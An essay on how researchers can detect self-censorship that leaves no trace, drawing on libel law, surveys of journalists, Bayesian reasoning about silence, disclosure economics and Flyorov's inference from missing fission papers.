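# Detecting self-censorship that leaves no visible trace

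## What self-censorship is and why it is hard to see

Self-censorship is holding back or softening something one could lawfully say, to avoid a feared consequence. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of a law, a legal threat or a contract deters speech beyond what the law or contract forbids. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in libel, which means publishing a statement that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or body ("defamation" also covers spoken statements). A similar question now arises for companies that test their own AI models for dangerous behaviour and choose which results to release.

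In an invented case, the editor of a small news site learns from two people inside a town council that a councillor steered a building contract to his brother's firm. The story is true, but neither source will testify, the council holds the documents that would prove it, and a solicitor warns the editor that defending a libel claim could cost more than the site earns in a year. She drops the story and runs a piece on parking charges instead. The councillor never has to file a claim or send a threatening letter. A researcher who counts libel cases would find the same number if the councillor had been honest.

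Real editors describe much the same thing, usually without naming the story. *Online chilling effects in England and Wales* (Townend, 2014) surveyed more than 200 journalists and community news bloggers. One of them, at a small organisation, said they had received public-interest information from more than one source but lacked the documents to survive a libel action. The organisation did not have the time or money to pursue some of these stories fully, and nobody outside it can check whether they were true.

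Court files record very little of this. In Townend's general sample of journalists and online writers, 46% reported at least one libel threat between 2008 and 2012, but only 12% of those threatened reported formal legal action. There were seven such cases, two of which went to trial. Among the publishers of small community sites, 35% had received threats, none of which reached court. More respondents had changed or abandoned material than had received any threat. The samples are small and the general one was self-selected, so the percentages are a poor guide to the press as a whole. The ordering is more believable, with changed or abandoned material the most common, then threats, then legal action. It agrees with Barendt and colleagues' conclusion, from interviews in the 1990s, that court actions are only a small, visible part of the problem.

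### What a libel plaintiff has to prove

Why would a true story frighten an editor at all? The answer lies in who has to prove what. Acheson and Wohlschlegel (2018), in *The Economics of Weaponized Defamation Lawsuits*, describe the English common-law approach, which American states broadly shared until 1964. The plaintiff had to show that the defendant had published a statement about him to a third party, and that it was defamatory, which in England meant that it tended to lower him in the estimation of "right-thinking members of society". The court then made three presumptions in his favour:

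- **Falsity.** The plaintiff did not have to prove the statement untrue. The publisher had to prove it true, or find another defence.
- **Malice.** In general the publisher's care and good faith were no defence. Even a publisher who had never heard of the plaintiff could lose.
- **Harm.** The plaintiff did not have to show any loss, and damages could exceed whatever injury he did prove.

England has since changed parts of this regime, notably in the Defamation Act 2013, but most arguments about chilling start from the older version. The presumption of falsity is the part that harms the invented editor, because the truth of her story protects her only if she can prove it with evidence a court will accept.

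The U.S. Supreme Court broke with the common law in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An elected commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued the newspaper over an advertisement that criticised the police response to civil rights protests. He had won $500,000, a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute, and other officials had sued over the same advertisement. The Court held that a public official can recover damages for a false statement about his official conduct only if he proves actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, ill will is irrelevant. In 1967 the Court extended the requirement to public figures.

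Justice William Brennan's opinion rests on a prediction that, even when truth is a defence, people may withhold criticism that is true and that they believe to be true, "because of doubt whether it can be proved in court" or because they fear the expense of proving it. So they "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", a phrase he took from an earlier case, *Speiser v. Randall*. He also borrowed the example of a bookseller who is criminally liable for any obscene book on his shelves, whether or not he knew what was in it. Such a bookseller will tend to stock only the books he has inspected, so lawful books disappear along with obscene ones.

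Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Say the councillor has a 20% chance of suing. The editor has a 90% chance of proving her story if he does. Losing would cost her £500,000, and winning would still leave her with £50,000 in legal costs she cannot recover. Her expected cost of publishing is

0.2 × (0.1 × £500,000 + 0.9 × £50,000) = £19,000.

If the story is worth £5,000 to the site, she drops it. Now give her the actual malice rule, and suppose it cuts her chance of losing to 1%. The expected cost becomes

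0.2 × (0.01 × £500,000 + 0.99 × £50,000) = £10,900.

She still drops it. The rule has removed most of the expected damages, but on these numbers the cost of winning is enough on its own to silence her. She doesn't count the town's interest in learning about the contract. Acheson and Wohlschlegel use a version of this point to argue that over-deterring speech is more worrying than over-deterring most other conduct, because the public loses a benefit when publishers become too careful.

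### The demand for hard facts

Brennan's argument about incentives is plausible, but his opinion contains no count of suppressed stories. Ten years later, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court required private citizens who sue for libel to prove some fault on the publisher's part, such as negligence. Brennan's colleague Justice Byron White dissented, objecting to a similar lack of evidence. He found it "quite incredible" that the threat of suits from private citizens was keeping the press from publishing the truth. "I know of no hard facts to support that proposition," he wrote, and he added that the majority had supplied none. He made the same complaint about the majority's fear of punitive damages, and he described the press as a concentrated, profitable industry that was not easily intimidated.

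White was writing here about suits by private citizens, not attacking *Sullivan*. In the same opinion, he accepted that the state cannot punish criticism of government and public officials.

White had a point about the state of the evidence. But a lack of hard facts is only weak evidence that nothing was being suppressed, because a story dropped out of fear leaves few facts behind. White also inferred his picture of a fearless press, from the size and profits of newspaper companies. Townend's survey gives some reason to doubt that inference. About six in ten of the journalists who wrote mainly for other people's publications, a group with better access to legal advice, said they abandoned public-interest stories over libel some of the time. About seven in ten of the non-journalists who ran their own community sites said they never did. Perhaps larger publishers are more careful because they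 have lawyers. But a survey of England in 2013 can't settle a dispute about America in 1974, and Townend's question covered plaintiffs of every kind.

Judges still rely on the idea of chill without agreeing on how to prove it. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, found the word "chill" in 110 of the 839 Supreme Court cases that mention speech and the First Amendment, but no test for when a claim of chill is good enough. The Court sometimes strikes down a law because of its chilling effect and sometimes refuses to hear the claim. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), it turned away plaintiffs who said that Army surveillance of domestic groups had inhibited their speech, ruling that a "subjective 'chill'" is no substitute for a specific, objective harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it rejected a claim on the same ground from lawyers and journalists who feared that the government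 would intercept their conversations. They could not show any interception, since the National Security Agency does not tell people when it listens. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky object that the Court was looking for the wrong injury, because the harm was the conversations that people had avoided, whether or not anyone was listening.

The European Court of Human Rights also held, in *M.D. and others v. Spain*, that merely alleging a chilling effect is not sufficient without clarifying the specific situation in which it occurred (quoted by Dirocie De León, Ospina Sánchez and Furfaro in *Chilling Effect on Freedom of Expression*). This is a reasonable requirement for litigants, but it means that courts will miss much of whatever chilling there is.

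### Which silences count

Even a perfect list of dropped stories would not measure the chilling effect, because some of those stories deserved to be dropped. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, addressed this problem in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), which Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, calls the first comprehensive account of the subject. Schauer treated chilling as a form of deterrence, in which fear of punishment keeps people from acting. In libel, the potential cost of liability and uncertainty about how a court would rule both add to that fear.

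Deterrence is also one of the purposes of libel law. A newspaper that drops a false accusation because it fears a lawsuit has behaved as legislators and judges hoped it would. According to Townend, Schauer reserved the word "invidious" for deterrence that spreads past its target and inhibits expression that the law is supposed to protect. A researcher who knows only how many fewer accusations newspapers print cannot tell how much of the loss is harmful. Suppose the number falls by 100 a year after a libel law becomes harsher. The harmful loss is ten stories if 90 of the missing accusations were false, but 90 stories if only ten were false.

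Penney thinks the deterrence account is too narrow and has weak empirical support. In his view, people mostly respond to a chill by conforming to what they take to be the accepted norm, so the chill shapes what they say as well as silencing them. Shaping clearly happens, though it is hard to establish whether it predominates. About six in ten of Townend's general sample said libel law led them to change public-interest stories substantially at least some of the time. The definition of self-censorship has to include such softening, because an editor who prints "questions remain about the contract" when she knows who steered it has still published an article, and counting articles would miss what she left out.

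Several other kinds of silence look the same as self-censorship from outside. Penney cites the psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal, who defines self-censorship as intentionally and voluntarily withholding information "in the absence of formal obstacles". This definition excludes silence imposed by a ban, such as a statute or a court order against publication. Such bans usually leave a text that someone can find, and they are uncommon in libel because English and American courts rarely forbid a defamatory statement in advance.

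Silence under a contract is harder to classify. A non-disclosure agreement legally bars an employee from revealing specified information, so she isn't self-censoring when she stays silent about it. But if she also stays silent about things the agreement doesn't cover, because she can't tell where it ends or can't afford a legal dispute, that additional silence is self-censorship and the contract has had a chilling effect.

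Ordinary editorial rejection is also different from self-censorship. Townend's respondents mentioned negotiations with sources, an editor's dislike of a polemical tone, and commercial pressure from advertisers. The editor's dislike is a matter of taste. Fear of losing an advertiser does produce self-censorship, but libel law doesn't cause it, so attributing every abandoned story to the law would overstate the law's effect. Justified secrecy is a separate case, in which a journalist withholds an informant's name, or a working recipe for a poison, to keep someone from harm.

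A useful test is to ask whether the item would appear if the threat were gone. The council story would, but the dull story and the informant's name would still be left out. The test is harder to apply to real people because their motives are mixed. An editor may say, and sincerely believe, that she dropped a story because it was "too thin", when in fact the solicitor frightened her.

### Dropped stories and subjects nobody touches

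Most of the examples so far concern a particular item that somebody cut or dropped. Barendt and colleagues (1997) distinguished this direct effect from a structural one, in which journalists avoid a whole subject because everyone in the newsroom already knows it is dangerous. One of Townend's respondents came close to describing the structural effect from experience, saying that specialist knowledge of defamation and privacy law kept them from "even thinking" of the kinds of story that might run into trouble.

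A direct effect may leave a draft, a lawyer's note or at least a memory, but a structural effect may leave none of these, which makes it harder to measure. If journalists in a thoroughly frightened newsroom are asked how many stories they dropped last year, they may truthfully answer "none", the same answer that journalists who fear nothing would give.

Evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere, mainly from four sources. The first is testimony from people about what they held back, which works best for particular items they remember and worst for ideas they never had. The second is gaps in published content. If similar newspapers write freely about a kind of person in one country and hardly at all in another with harsher libel law, fear is one possible explanation, though countries differ in many other ways. The third is changes in the law, which offer a cleaner comparison. If fear is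 holding speech back, some of that speech should appear when the fear is reduced, for instance after a legislature passes an anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly dismiss suits meant to silence critics through cost and delay. The fourth is records that nobody meant to publish, such as drafts, internal emails and test logs. These can show the missing item itself, but they tend to surface through leaks and lawsuits, so they come disproportionately from organisations that were already in trouble.

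## Deciding what should have been published and what its absence shows

Each of these kinds of evidence depends on a comparison with the expected record, which is what people would have published without the threat. Nobody can observe that record, so a researcher has to estimate it, and she should do this before she looks for gaps. Suppose she searches a newspaper's archive for 50 subjects, and each has a 5% chance of going unmentioned in a given year for reasons unrelated to the threat. There is a 92% chance that at least one will be missing that year, and once she knows which, she can easily think of a reason editors might have feared it.

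A researcher's expectation of what should have been published can come from the publisher's own habits, from similar publishers who don't face the threat, or from a promise or legal duty to publish by a certain date. The expected number of stories also has to be high enough that their absence is unlikely to be chance. If stories on a subject appear independently at an average of three a year, about 5% of years will have none by chance. At an average of one a year, 37% will. A small news site that manages one council investigation in a good year could go a year without one for many reasons other than self-censorship.

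### What the public sees

Something has to get through several stages before the public can read about it:

published items = events × share noticed × share written up × share released

Take two invented towns. In the first, councillors commit 100 acts of misconduct in a decade. Reporters notice half of them, write up 80% of what they notice and publish half of what they write:

100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 stories.

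In the second town there are only 25 acts of misconduct, but reporters notice them all, write up 80% and publish everything they write:

25 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 20 stories.

In each of two towns, editors publish 20 stories. Editors in the first town also withhold another 20 finished stories, while those in the second withhold none. Because the published totals are the same, a researcher needs outside information about at least some of the factors behind them, such as an auditor's count of irregular contracts or a folder of unpublished drafts.

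The expected record in the first town depends on which stages fear affects. If it affects only the last stage, the expected record is 40 stories, the number readers would see if editors released everything. But if reporters have also stopped going to planning meetings because nobody will print what they find there, fear has lowered the share of misconduct they notice as well. If they would otherwise notice 70% of it, the expected record is 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 56 stories, and 36 are missing rather than 20. The additional 16, which were never drafted, are the structural effect from the previous section.

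In 2014, the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed a similar breakdown for single events. Historians often argue that an event didn't happen because a writer who should have mentioned it didn't. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out the three questions McGrew would ask. If the event had happened, how likely would the writer have been to notice it? If he noticed it, how likely would he have been to record it? If he recorded it, how likely is it that the record would have survived and that historians would know of it?

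Multiplying the three answers gives roughly the chance that we would have a record if the event was real. If each answer is 0.9, that chance is 0.73, and a historian who began undecided should end up about 79% confident that the event never happened. If each is 0.67, her confidence should stay below 60%, so the missing record doesn't support much of a conclusion.

Silence is weaker evidence still when the source is second-hand. Milstead's example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never mentions that Papias referred to them. Papias would have had to notice, record and pass on the information, and then Eusebius would have had to do the same, so there are six probabilities to multiply. A historian who started out undecided would end up about 79% confident in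 Cassels's conclusion if each probability were 0.95, but only 51% confident if each were 0.6. The same problem arises when someone searches a database of news stories for an accident and finds nothing, because a newspaper would have had to report the accident and the database's compiler would have had to include the story.

### Bayes' rule for silence

The historians McGrew discusses infer from silence that nothing happened, whereas people who allege suppression infer that something happened and somebody hid it. A given silence favours one conclusion or the other depending on how likely it would have been if there were nothing to hide.

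In the case of the councillor and his brother's firm, there would also be no story if the councillor were honest. The lack of a story therefore makes his corruption slightly less probable, not more. Silence is evidence that someone is hiding bad news only if they would probably have reported good news, so a missing annual report is usually much better evidence than a missing news story about a scandal.

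Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, write the general rule in terms of odds. For a hidden bad result it becomes:

odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the bad result exists ÷ chance of silence if it doesn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. If it equals 1, the silence is uninformative. Young and colleagues illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which is supposed to orbit the Sun but is too small to detect from Earth. We would not see it whether or not it was there, so the lack of sightings is no reason to change our minds about whether it exists.

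For an invented example with a more useful ratio, imagine a chemical firm that tests the river below its plant every year and normally posts the results by June. This year June passes and no report appears. Before the deadline, a researcher thought there was a 0.3 probability that the tests had found something bad. She estimates that the firm would stay silent with probability 0.6 if they had, and with probability 0.2 if they hadn't, since reports are sometimes just late. The probability of a bad result is now

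(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 = 0.56.

But suppose she has overestimated the firm's punctuality, and it misses half its deadlines even when the results are good. The 0.2 becomes 0.5, and the answer falls to 0.18 ÷ 0.53 = 0.34, hardly more than she started with, even though she hasn't changed her estimates of how likely a bad result was or how willing the firm would be to hide it.

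The 0.56 is the probability that a bad result exists, not the probability that the firm suppressed one. A firm with a bad result might still have missed the deadline for ordinary reasons. If ordinary lateness accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6, the probability that the firm has a bad result and withheld it because it was bad is 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. The probability that the firm withheld it for fear of a lawsuit, rather than out of embarrassment, must be lower still.

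The philosopher John Lange, whom Milstead quotes, thought in 1966 that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to determine the probabilities for a one-off historical event. Milstead therefore uses a range, from the strongest values anyone could reasonably grant to the weakest. This seems right to me, though the range can be too wide to settle the question. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) instead evaluates arguments from silence by the arguer's perceived authority and the audience's willingness to accept the argument. That may well describe how such arguments succeed in practice, but an audience can willingly accept a wrong conclusion.

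The chance that a silence has an innocent explanation is usually the easiest number to underestimate, because it is the sum of the chances of many ordinary ones. The table groups the common explanations by the stage at which they operate.

| Stage | Innocent explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Nothing happened | Compare with an independent count, such as an audit |
| Noticed | Nobody looked, or the test was too weak to find anything | Look at staffing, budgets and test schedules |
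| Written up | The result was dull or inconclusive, or the author left | See whether dull results usually appear |
| Released | The report is late | Measure the usual delay |
| Released | Secrecy protects someone, such as an informant | See whether the publisher also withholds similar material that would flatter it |
| Released | The item came out elsewhere or under another name | Search other outlets and ask the publisher |
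| Found by the researcher | The search missed it | Run the same search for items known to exist |

### Several signs at once

Researchers rarely rely on a single silence. Suppose the chemical firm's chief scientist also cancels a conference talk about the river, and that a cancellation is also three times as likely if there is a bad result as if there isn't (0.6 against 0.2). The two ratios can be multiplied only if, given whether there is a bad result, one silence doesn't make the other more or less likely. In that case the combined ratio is 9, which raises the probability of a bad result to 0.79.

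This is only valid if the two signs are independent once we know whether the bad result exists. Here they probably aren't. A merger might have led the firm's lawyers to freeze all public statements, in which case the report and the talk would have disappeared together. The correct calculation uses the second sign's probability given the first:

combined ratio = ratio for the first sign × ratio for the second sign, given that the first has occurred

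Suppose the same office decides whether the report is published and whether the talk goes ahead, so that the chance that neither appears is 0.55 with a bad result and 0.18 without one. The combined ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.18, or about 3.1, so the cancelled talk raises the probability of a bad result only from 0.56 to 0.57. Now suppose instead that an angling club with no connection to the firm reports dead fish downstream, which is twice as likely if the result was bad. That would raise the probability from 0.56 to 0.72, even though dead fish, taken alone, are a weaker sign than a cancelled talk.

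It is easy to make the same mistake with testimony, because ten journalists who all say that a subject can't be covered may have heard it from the same lawyer.

### When silence gives the worst away

So far we have estimated the chance of silence from experience. Economists have tried to derive it from what the silent party stands to gain. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a result now known as unraveling, which predicts that under certain conditions almost nobody can hide anything.

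In a simple model, a seller knows the quality of her product, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). She can prove the quality at no cost or stay silent, but she can't fake the proof. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, they would estimate its quality at 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to reveal it. Buyers would realise that only sellers with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent, and would lower their estimate to 2. A seller with a 3 would then gain by revealing it, which would lower the average to 1.5, so a seller with a 2 would reveal it too. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, so buyers can safely infer that any silent seller has the worst product.

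This requires buyers to know that the seller has the information and to interpret it as she does. If disclosure is costly, for instance because it invites a lawsuit, some sellers with middling results will also keep quiet, and buyers will no longer be able to infer from silence that a seller's results are among the worst.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings, such as their own earnings forecasts. His answer was that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

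Suppose that only half the sellers in the example have tested their product, and those who haven't can't prove it. In equilibrium, sellers who have tested disclose a 3, 4 or 5 and stay silent about a 1 or 2. Buyers value a silent seller's product at about 2.6, because five in seven silent sellers have never tested. If instead 90% of sellers have tested, only those who found a 1 hide their result. Buyers then value a silent seller's product at about 1.7, and nearly two in three silent sellers are hiding a bad result.

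Whether a silent party ever had the evidence is one of the most useful things a researcher can find out about it. Registers of studies help because they list research before anyone knows the results. An AI developer's system card is harder to interpret, since a test missing from it may be one that nobody ran. The theory fits organisations that report on themselves much better than it fits newspapers. The editor with the council story isn't hiding anything bad about her own site, and her readers have no reason to think less of the site when she prints nothing about the contract.

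*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unraveling prediction in laboratory experiments, using a simple game in which a sender holds private information that a receiver would like to know. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The amount they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Unraveling is incomplete in these conditions because senders with bad news correctly expect to benefit from withholding it.

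Young and colleagues got a more flattering picture of the audience, although they asked a different question. They had 325 British participants read eight imaginary dialogues about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. The researchers varied three things:

- whether the honest answer that would help the politician was yes or no;
- whether the politician was the finance minister or a junior member with no role in finance;
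- whether the question came in Parliament, where participants were to assume that lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street.

Participants generally took the silence as a sign that the true answer was unwelcome to the politician. They drew this conclusion more strongly about the minister, who would know the answer, and in Parliament, where a false denial was riskier. A Bayesian model built on background assumptions from a separate group of 49 people explained 98% of the variation in the eight average answers.

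Eight averages from made-up dialogues are a fairly easy test, and the model was measured against other people's assumptions rather than the truth. Someone can reason correctly from silence and still be too trusting if she starts with too high an opinion of the source. It probably also matters that Young and colleagues' participants heard about a politician ignoring a direct question, because most suppressed stories involve no question that anyone could notice going unanswered.

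### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The best-known successful inference from silence concerns the atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without anything striking them, in 1940. After the German invasion, Flyorov served as a lieutenant in a reconnaissance squadron and followed foreign research on uranium in his spare time. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that he noticed that papers on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war, had vanished. In the Linda Hall Library's account, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years.

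Flyorov concluded that foreign governments had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of science at the State Defence Committee, and to Stalin, urging a Soviet programme.

Flyorov had unusually good reason to expect more fission papers, because the field was busy and its next question was obvious. In February 1941 another Soviet scientist had cited "numerous recent research papers", most of them foreign, as grounds for thinking that a chain reaction in uranium was possible (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). If the journals Flyorov could get normally carried ten fission papers a year (an invented figure), and papers appeared independently of one another, the probability of two years with none would be about two in a billion.

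Accidents needn't be independent, of course, so the strength of his inference depends on how badly the shared innocent explanations fit:

- **The journals hadn't reached him.** Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a Russian science site's anniversary article, says that fresh foreign journals did come into his hands, and that it was the nuclear articles that were missing from them.
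- **Physicists had lost interest.** This is hard to believe so soon after the discovery of fission, and harder still for three countries at once.
- **The war had interrupted research.** That could account for some of the British and German silence, but the United States didn't enter the war until December 1941, and a general interruption should have thinned out other subjects as well.
- **Western physicists were snubbing the Soviets.** Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, notes that the Americans never responded to the Soviet fission discovery, and suggests the Nazi-Soviet pact as a reason. It might explain why they ignored Soviet work. It doesn't explain why they stopped publishing their own.

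Secrecy, on the other hand, would produce almost exactly what Flyorov saw, with one subject missing while the journals kept publishing. The many missing papers had a common cause here too, but a common cause weakens the case only when it is innocent, and this one was the secrecy he was trying to detect.

According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, shortly after the invasion of June 1941 Soviet intelligence reported large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. These separate reports confirm that Flyorov was right about the Anglo-American side, but they also mean that his letter was only part of what moved the Kremlin. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated documents from the period, says that both scientists and intelligence reports prodded Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943.

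The missing papers were good evidence that fission work was secret, but Flyorov couldn't reliably judge from them how far it had got. Germany's fission papers had vanished along with America's, yet the German project never came close to producing a bomb. I'd also be cautious about treating the case as typical. We remember it because Flyorov was right, and an officer who wrongly deduced a secret weapon from a gap in the journals would probably have been forgotten.

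### What would count against suppression

A researcher who takes silence as evidence of a hidden bad result must also take publication as evidence against one. In the first version of the river example, the firm had a 0.32 chance of staying silent, and silence raised the probability of a bad result from 0.3 to 0.56. If the report had appeared on time, the researcher should have lowered that probability to 0.12 ÷ 0.68, about 0.18, before reading it. If she would have called a punctual report a whitewash and kept that probability at 0.3 or above, she had no grounds to raise it when the report didn't appear.

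She can make the claim more exposed by saying in advance what she expects to find. Suppose she thinks the firm held back its river report because residents downstream are suing it. Several findings would then count against her:

- the firm was already missing its deadlines before the residents sued;
- similar firms that face no lawsuit are just as late;
- the firm's reports from plants outside the lawsuit, including flattering ones, are also missing;
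- internal schedules show that nobody took any samples this year;
- the lawsuit ends, and the report still doesn't appear.

None of these would be conclusive. Similar firms might fear lawsuits of their own, and a legal department may stay cautious for a while after a case settles. But she has to decide before the settlement how long a delay that caution could explain. If she allows six months and the report still hasn't appeared after two years, she should become less confident that the lawsuit held it back.

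## Asking the people who may have kept silent

A researcher who suspects that fear of a lawsuit kept a story out of a newspaper could ask the editor, who knows whether the story existed and usually has some idea why it didn't run. But the editor may have reasons to lie, and if she learned years ago to avoid a whole subject, she may have no dropped stories to remember.

### Interviews

Barendt and colleagues relied on interviews with print and television journalists for their study of English libel law in the 1990s. In *Reality and Myth*, a thesis on defamation law in New Zealand, Cheer (2008) quotes research of this kind in which "virtually every interviewee, in all branches of the media" stressed the law's "lottery aspect". This fits Schauer's theory, since an editor who can't predict how a court will rule has reason to be cautious even about stories she believes are safe.

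American journalists told similar stories. *An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect*, by Renas, Hartmann and Walker, describes a 1985 article for which the journalist Michael Massing conducted more than 150 interviews with editors and media lawyers. He collected many examples of editors who said they had decided not to publish because they feared a defamation suit. Editors whose papers had paid damages seemed particularly sensitive to the threat.

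Interviews work best when they lead to a particular story. In 2023 researchers at the University of Sheffield interviewed 31 journalists and editors, four media lawyers and 14 experts from regulators, campaign groups and press bodies. A journalist at *Schools Week*, a British education paper, told them about a planned story on consultants' daily rates, which had briefly appeared on a government website by mistake. The consulting firm threatened to seek an injunction, a court order against publication, and the story never ran. Fighting the injunction properly would probably have cost more than £100,000 whatever the outcome.

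A researcher can try to check an account like this one, since there should be a letter from the firm, a draft of the story and perhaps an archived copy of the web page. Researchers are more likely to hear such accounts if they ask about events rather than attitudes. An editor asked "Does libel law affect your work?" will give her opinion of libel law. If she is asked instead what became of the last five investigations her reporters started, she has to go through them one by one, and the researcher can ask to see the email that ended each of them.

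Interviews don't measure how common any of this is. In the Sheffield study, 19 of the 31 journalists raised defamation without prompting, as did all four lawyers and 11 of the 14 experts. This doesn't mean that about 60% of British journalists censor themselves over libel. The researchers apparently didn't choose the 31 at random from the profession, judging by how small and varied the group was, and a journalist can worry about libel without ever dropping a story over it.

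Interviewers can also return after the law has changed. In *Defamation Law and Free Speech* (2004), Weaver, Kenyon and colleagues compared two rounds of interviews with the British media, one that some of them had conducted in the early 1990s and another from 2003 and 2004. Between the two rounds, the House of Lords decided *Reynolds v. Times Newspapers* (1999), which gave the media more protection when they report on matters of public interest. Weaver and colleagues concluded that the decision had affected how the English media worked, though less dramatically than *Sullivan* had affected the American press.

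They found it hard to say how large the effect was. Some outlets were acting on the new protection while others remained very cautious, and other changes to the law and court procedure had come at around the same time. An interviewee can describe what her paper does now, but she doesn't know what it would be doing if that decision had been the only change.

### Denial, exaggeration and habit

Editors have reasons both to understate and to overstate the effect of libel law. *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (Bedi, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick, who says journalists may not want to admit that they gave up their principles for fear of litigation, or may exaggerate the law's influence to play down their other reasons for dropping a story. Someone who campaigns for looser libel laws has a further motive to exaggerate, since a large chilling effect is an argument for reform.

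A journalist who has absorbed a taboo will mislead the researcher without meaning to. Suppose that in a newsroom of 100 people, 30 have knowingly dropped a story out of fear, 20 avoid a subject from habit, and 50 are unaffected. If 10 of the 30 deny dropping a story, 10 of the 50 falsely claim to have dropped one, and the 20 answer no, a survey will count 30 people who have dropped stories. That total matches the number who knowingly did so, even though a third of the people who said yes were wrong. It is also 20 below the number whose work fear has shaped.

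It isn't always obvious which of these errors explains a disagreement. Many of the lawyers and experts in the Sheffield study worried about the National Security Act 2023, which widened the British government's powers against espionage and foreign interference, but working reporters mostly didn't. The experts may have been exaggerating a threat it is their job to watch for. The reporters may not have caught up with a new law, or may not have covered the kind of story it might affect. A reporter might also avoid those stories because everyone in the newsroom regards them as trouble, in which case her lack of worry would be a symptom of the chill.

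Asking people at different levels of an organisation can help. One of Townend's respondents suggested that a news editor might report spiking more stories than a junior reporter, because the editor sees everything reporters pitch. But the editor doesn't see ideas that reporters decided not to pitch. Newcomers from another newsroom may be more useful than either, since they are still learning which subjects to leave alone and may remember someone telling them.

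People can also be wrong about why they kept quiet. For the thesis *Defamation, privacy & the ‘chill’*, Townend (2014) surveyed journalists and interviewed legal specialists, and found several causes of silence besides the law. Local bloggers may avoid a topic because of how their neighbours would react. National journalists may neglect a story because they would lose access to a source. If a questionnaire mentions only libel, some of these silences will probably be counted as caused by libel.

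### Surveys in New Zealand and England

Cheer's own research found less chilling than the usual account suggests. In 2001 she posted a questionnaire to media organisations across New Zealand, including newspapers, broadcasters, magazines, book publishers and advertising agencies. Among other things, she asked what material they considered risky, who made the final decision to publish it, whether they altered it, and how many threats and formal claims they had received since 1996. She also sent an adapted version to defamation lawyers and searched the defamation files in the country's main High Court registries.

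She concluded that the law had some chilling effect on the New Zealand media but not an excessive one, a finding she called somewhat surprising. Each set of data seemed to corroborate the one before. This agreement makes her account of threats and lawsuits more believable, because if journalists had exaggerated the number of claims against them, their numbers would not have matched the court files. It supports her conclusion about stories that never appeared less strongly. A defamation lawyer hears about a story only when somebody is worried enough to consult one, so all three sources could miss the same unpublished stories.

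Calling a chilling effect "excessive" also requires a judgement that no survey can provide. Cheer argued that New Zealand's judges should apply the country's Bill of Rights more fully in defamation cases, to protect against whatever chilling effects existed. One of her examiners, John Smillie, praised the empirical study but thought this proposal inconsistent with its results. Cheer and another examiner disagreed, arguing that she was advocating the continued development of something already present in the law. How much reform a modest chill justifies depends on how valuable the missing stories were and how many of them deserved to be dropped, and Cheer's respondents could not have told her either with much confidence.

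Townend's two surveys of 2013 show how much can depend on who answers. She advertised one through media industry websites and her own contacts on social media, and received 107 usable replies. She thought that people who had already had trouble with libel or privacy law were more likely to take part. For the other, she emailed 225 publishers of community websites, hoping to reach people who might never have considered the subject, and received 86 usable replies.

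In the first group, 57% said they abandoned public-interest stories over libel some of the time, while 61% of the second group said they never did. How the groups were recruited may explain part of the gap. The kind of work they do may also contribute, because in separate research on more than 180 community sites, only four in ten said they had begun a campaign or investigation in the previous two years. A site that runs no investigations has few stories to abandon, and its owner would truthfully tick "none of the time" whether he avoids investigations out of fear or because he prefers to cover events such as village fêtes.

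A researcher can also miss things because she didn't think to ask about them. One respondent emailed Townend that her questions overlooked threats that end when the publisher quietly removes or changes an article, without any formal claim. She added a question to the second survey, and 24 community publishers described what had happened to 148 threats. Complainants had dropped 113 of them. Another 32 had ended with an apology, a correction or the removal of material, and no court would have a record of those. One community publisher reported more than 50 threats, so a third of the answers may depend on one person's memory.

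### One story under three laws

Renas and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by giving editors stories to judge. An editor who has never considered a story about the police chief can still say whether she would print one. In January and February 1986 they posted a questionnaire to the managing editors of all 1,688 American daily newspapers in a trade yearbook. They asked how willing each editor would be to publish four items, on a scale from 0 (absolutely unwilling) to 10 (absolutely willing), under three rules:

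- **Actual malice**, the rule that American public officials already faced.
- **Negligence**, under which a newspaper can owe damages for a false, defamatory statement if it didn't take reasonable care to check it.
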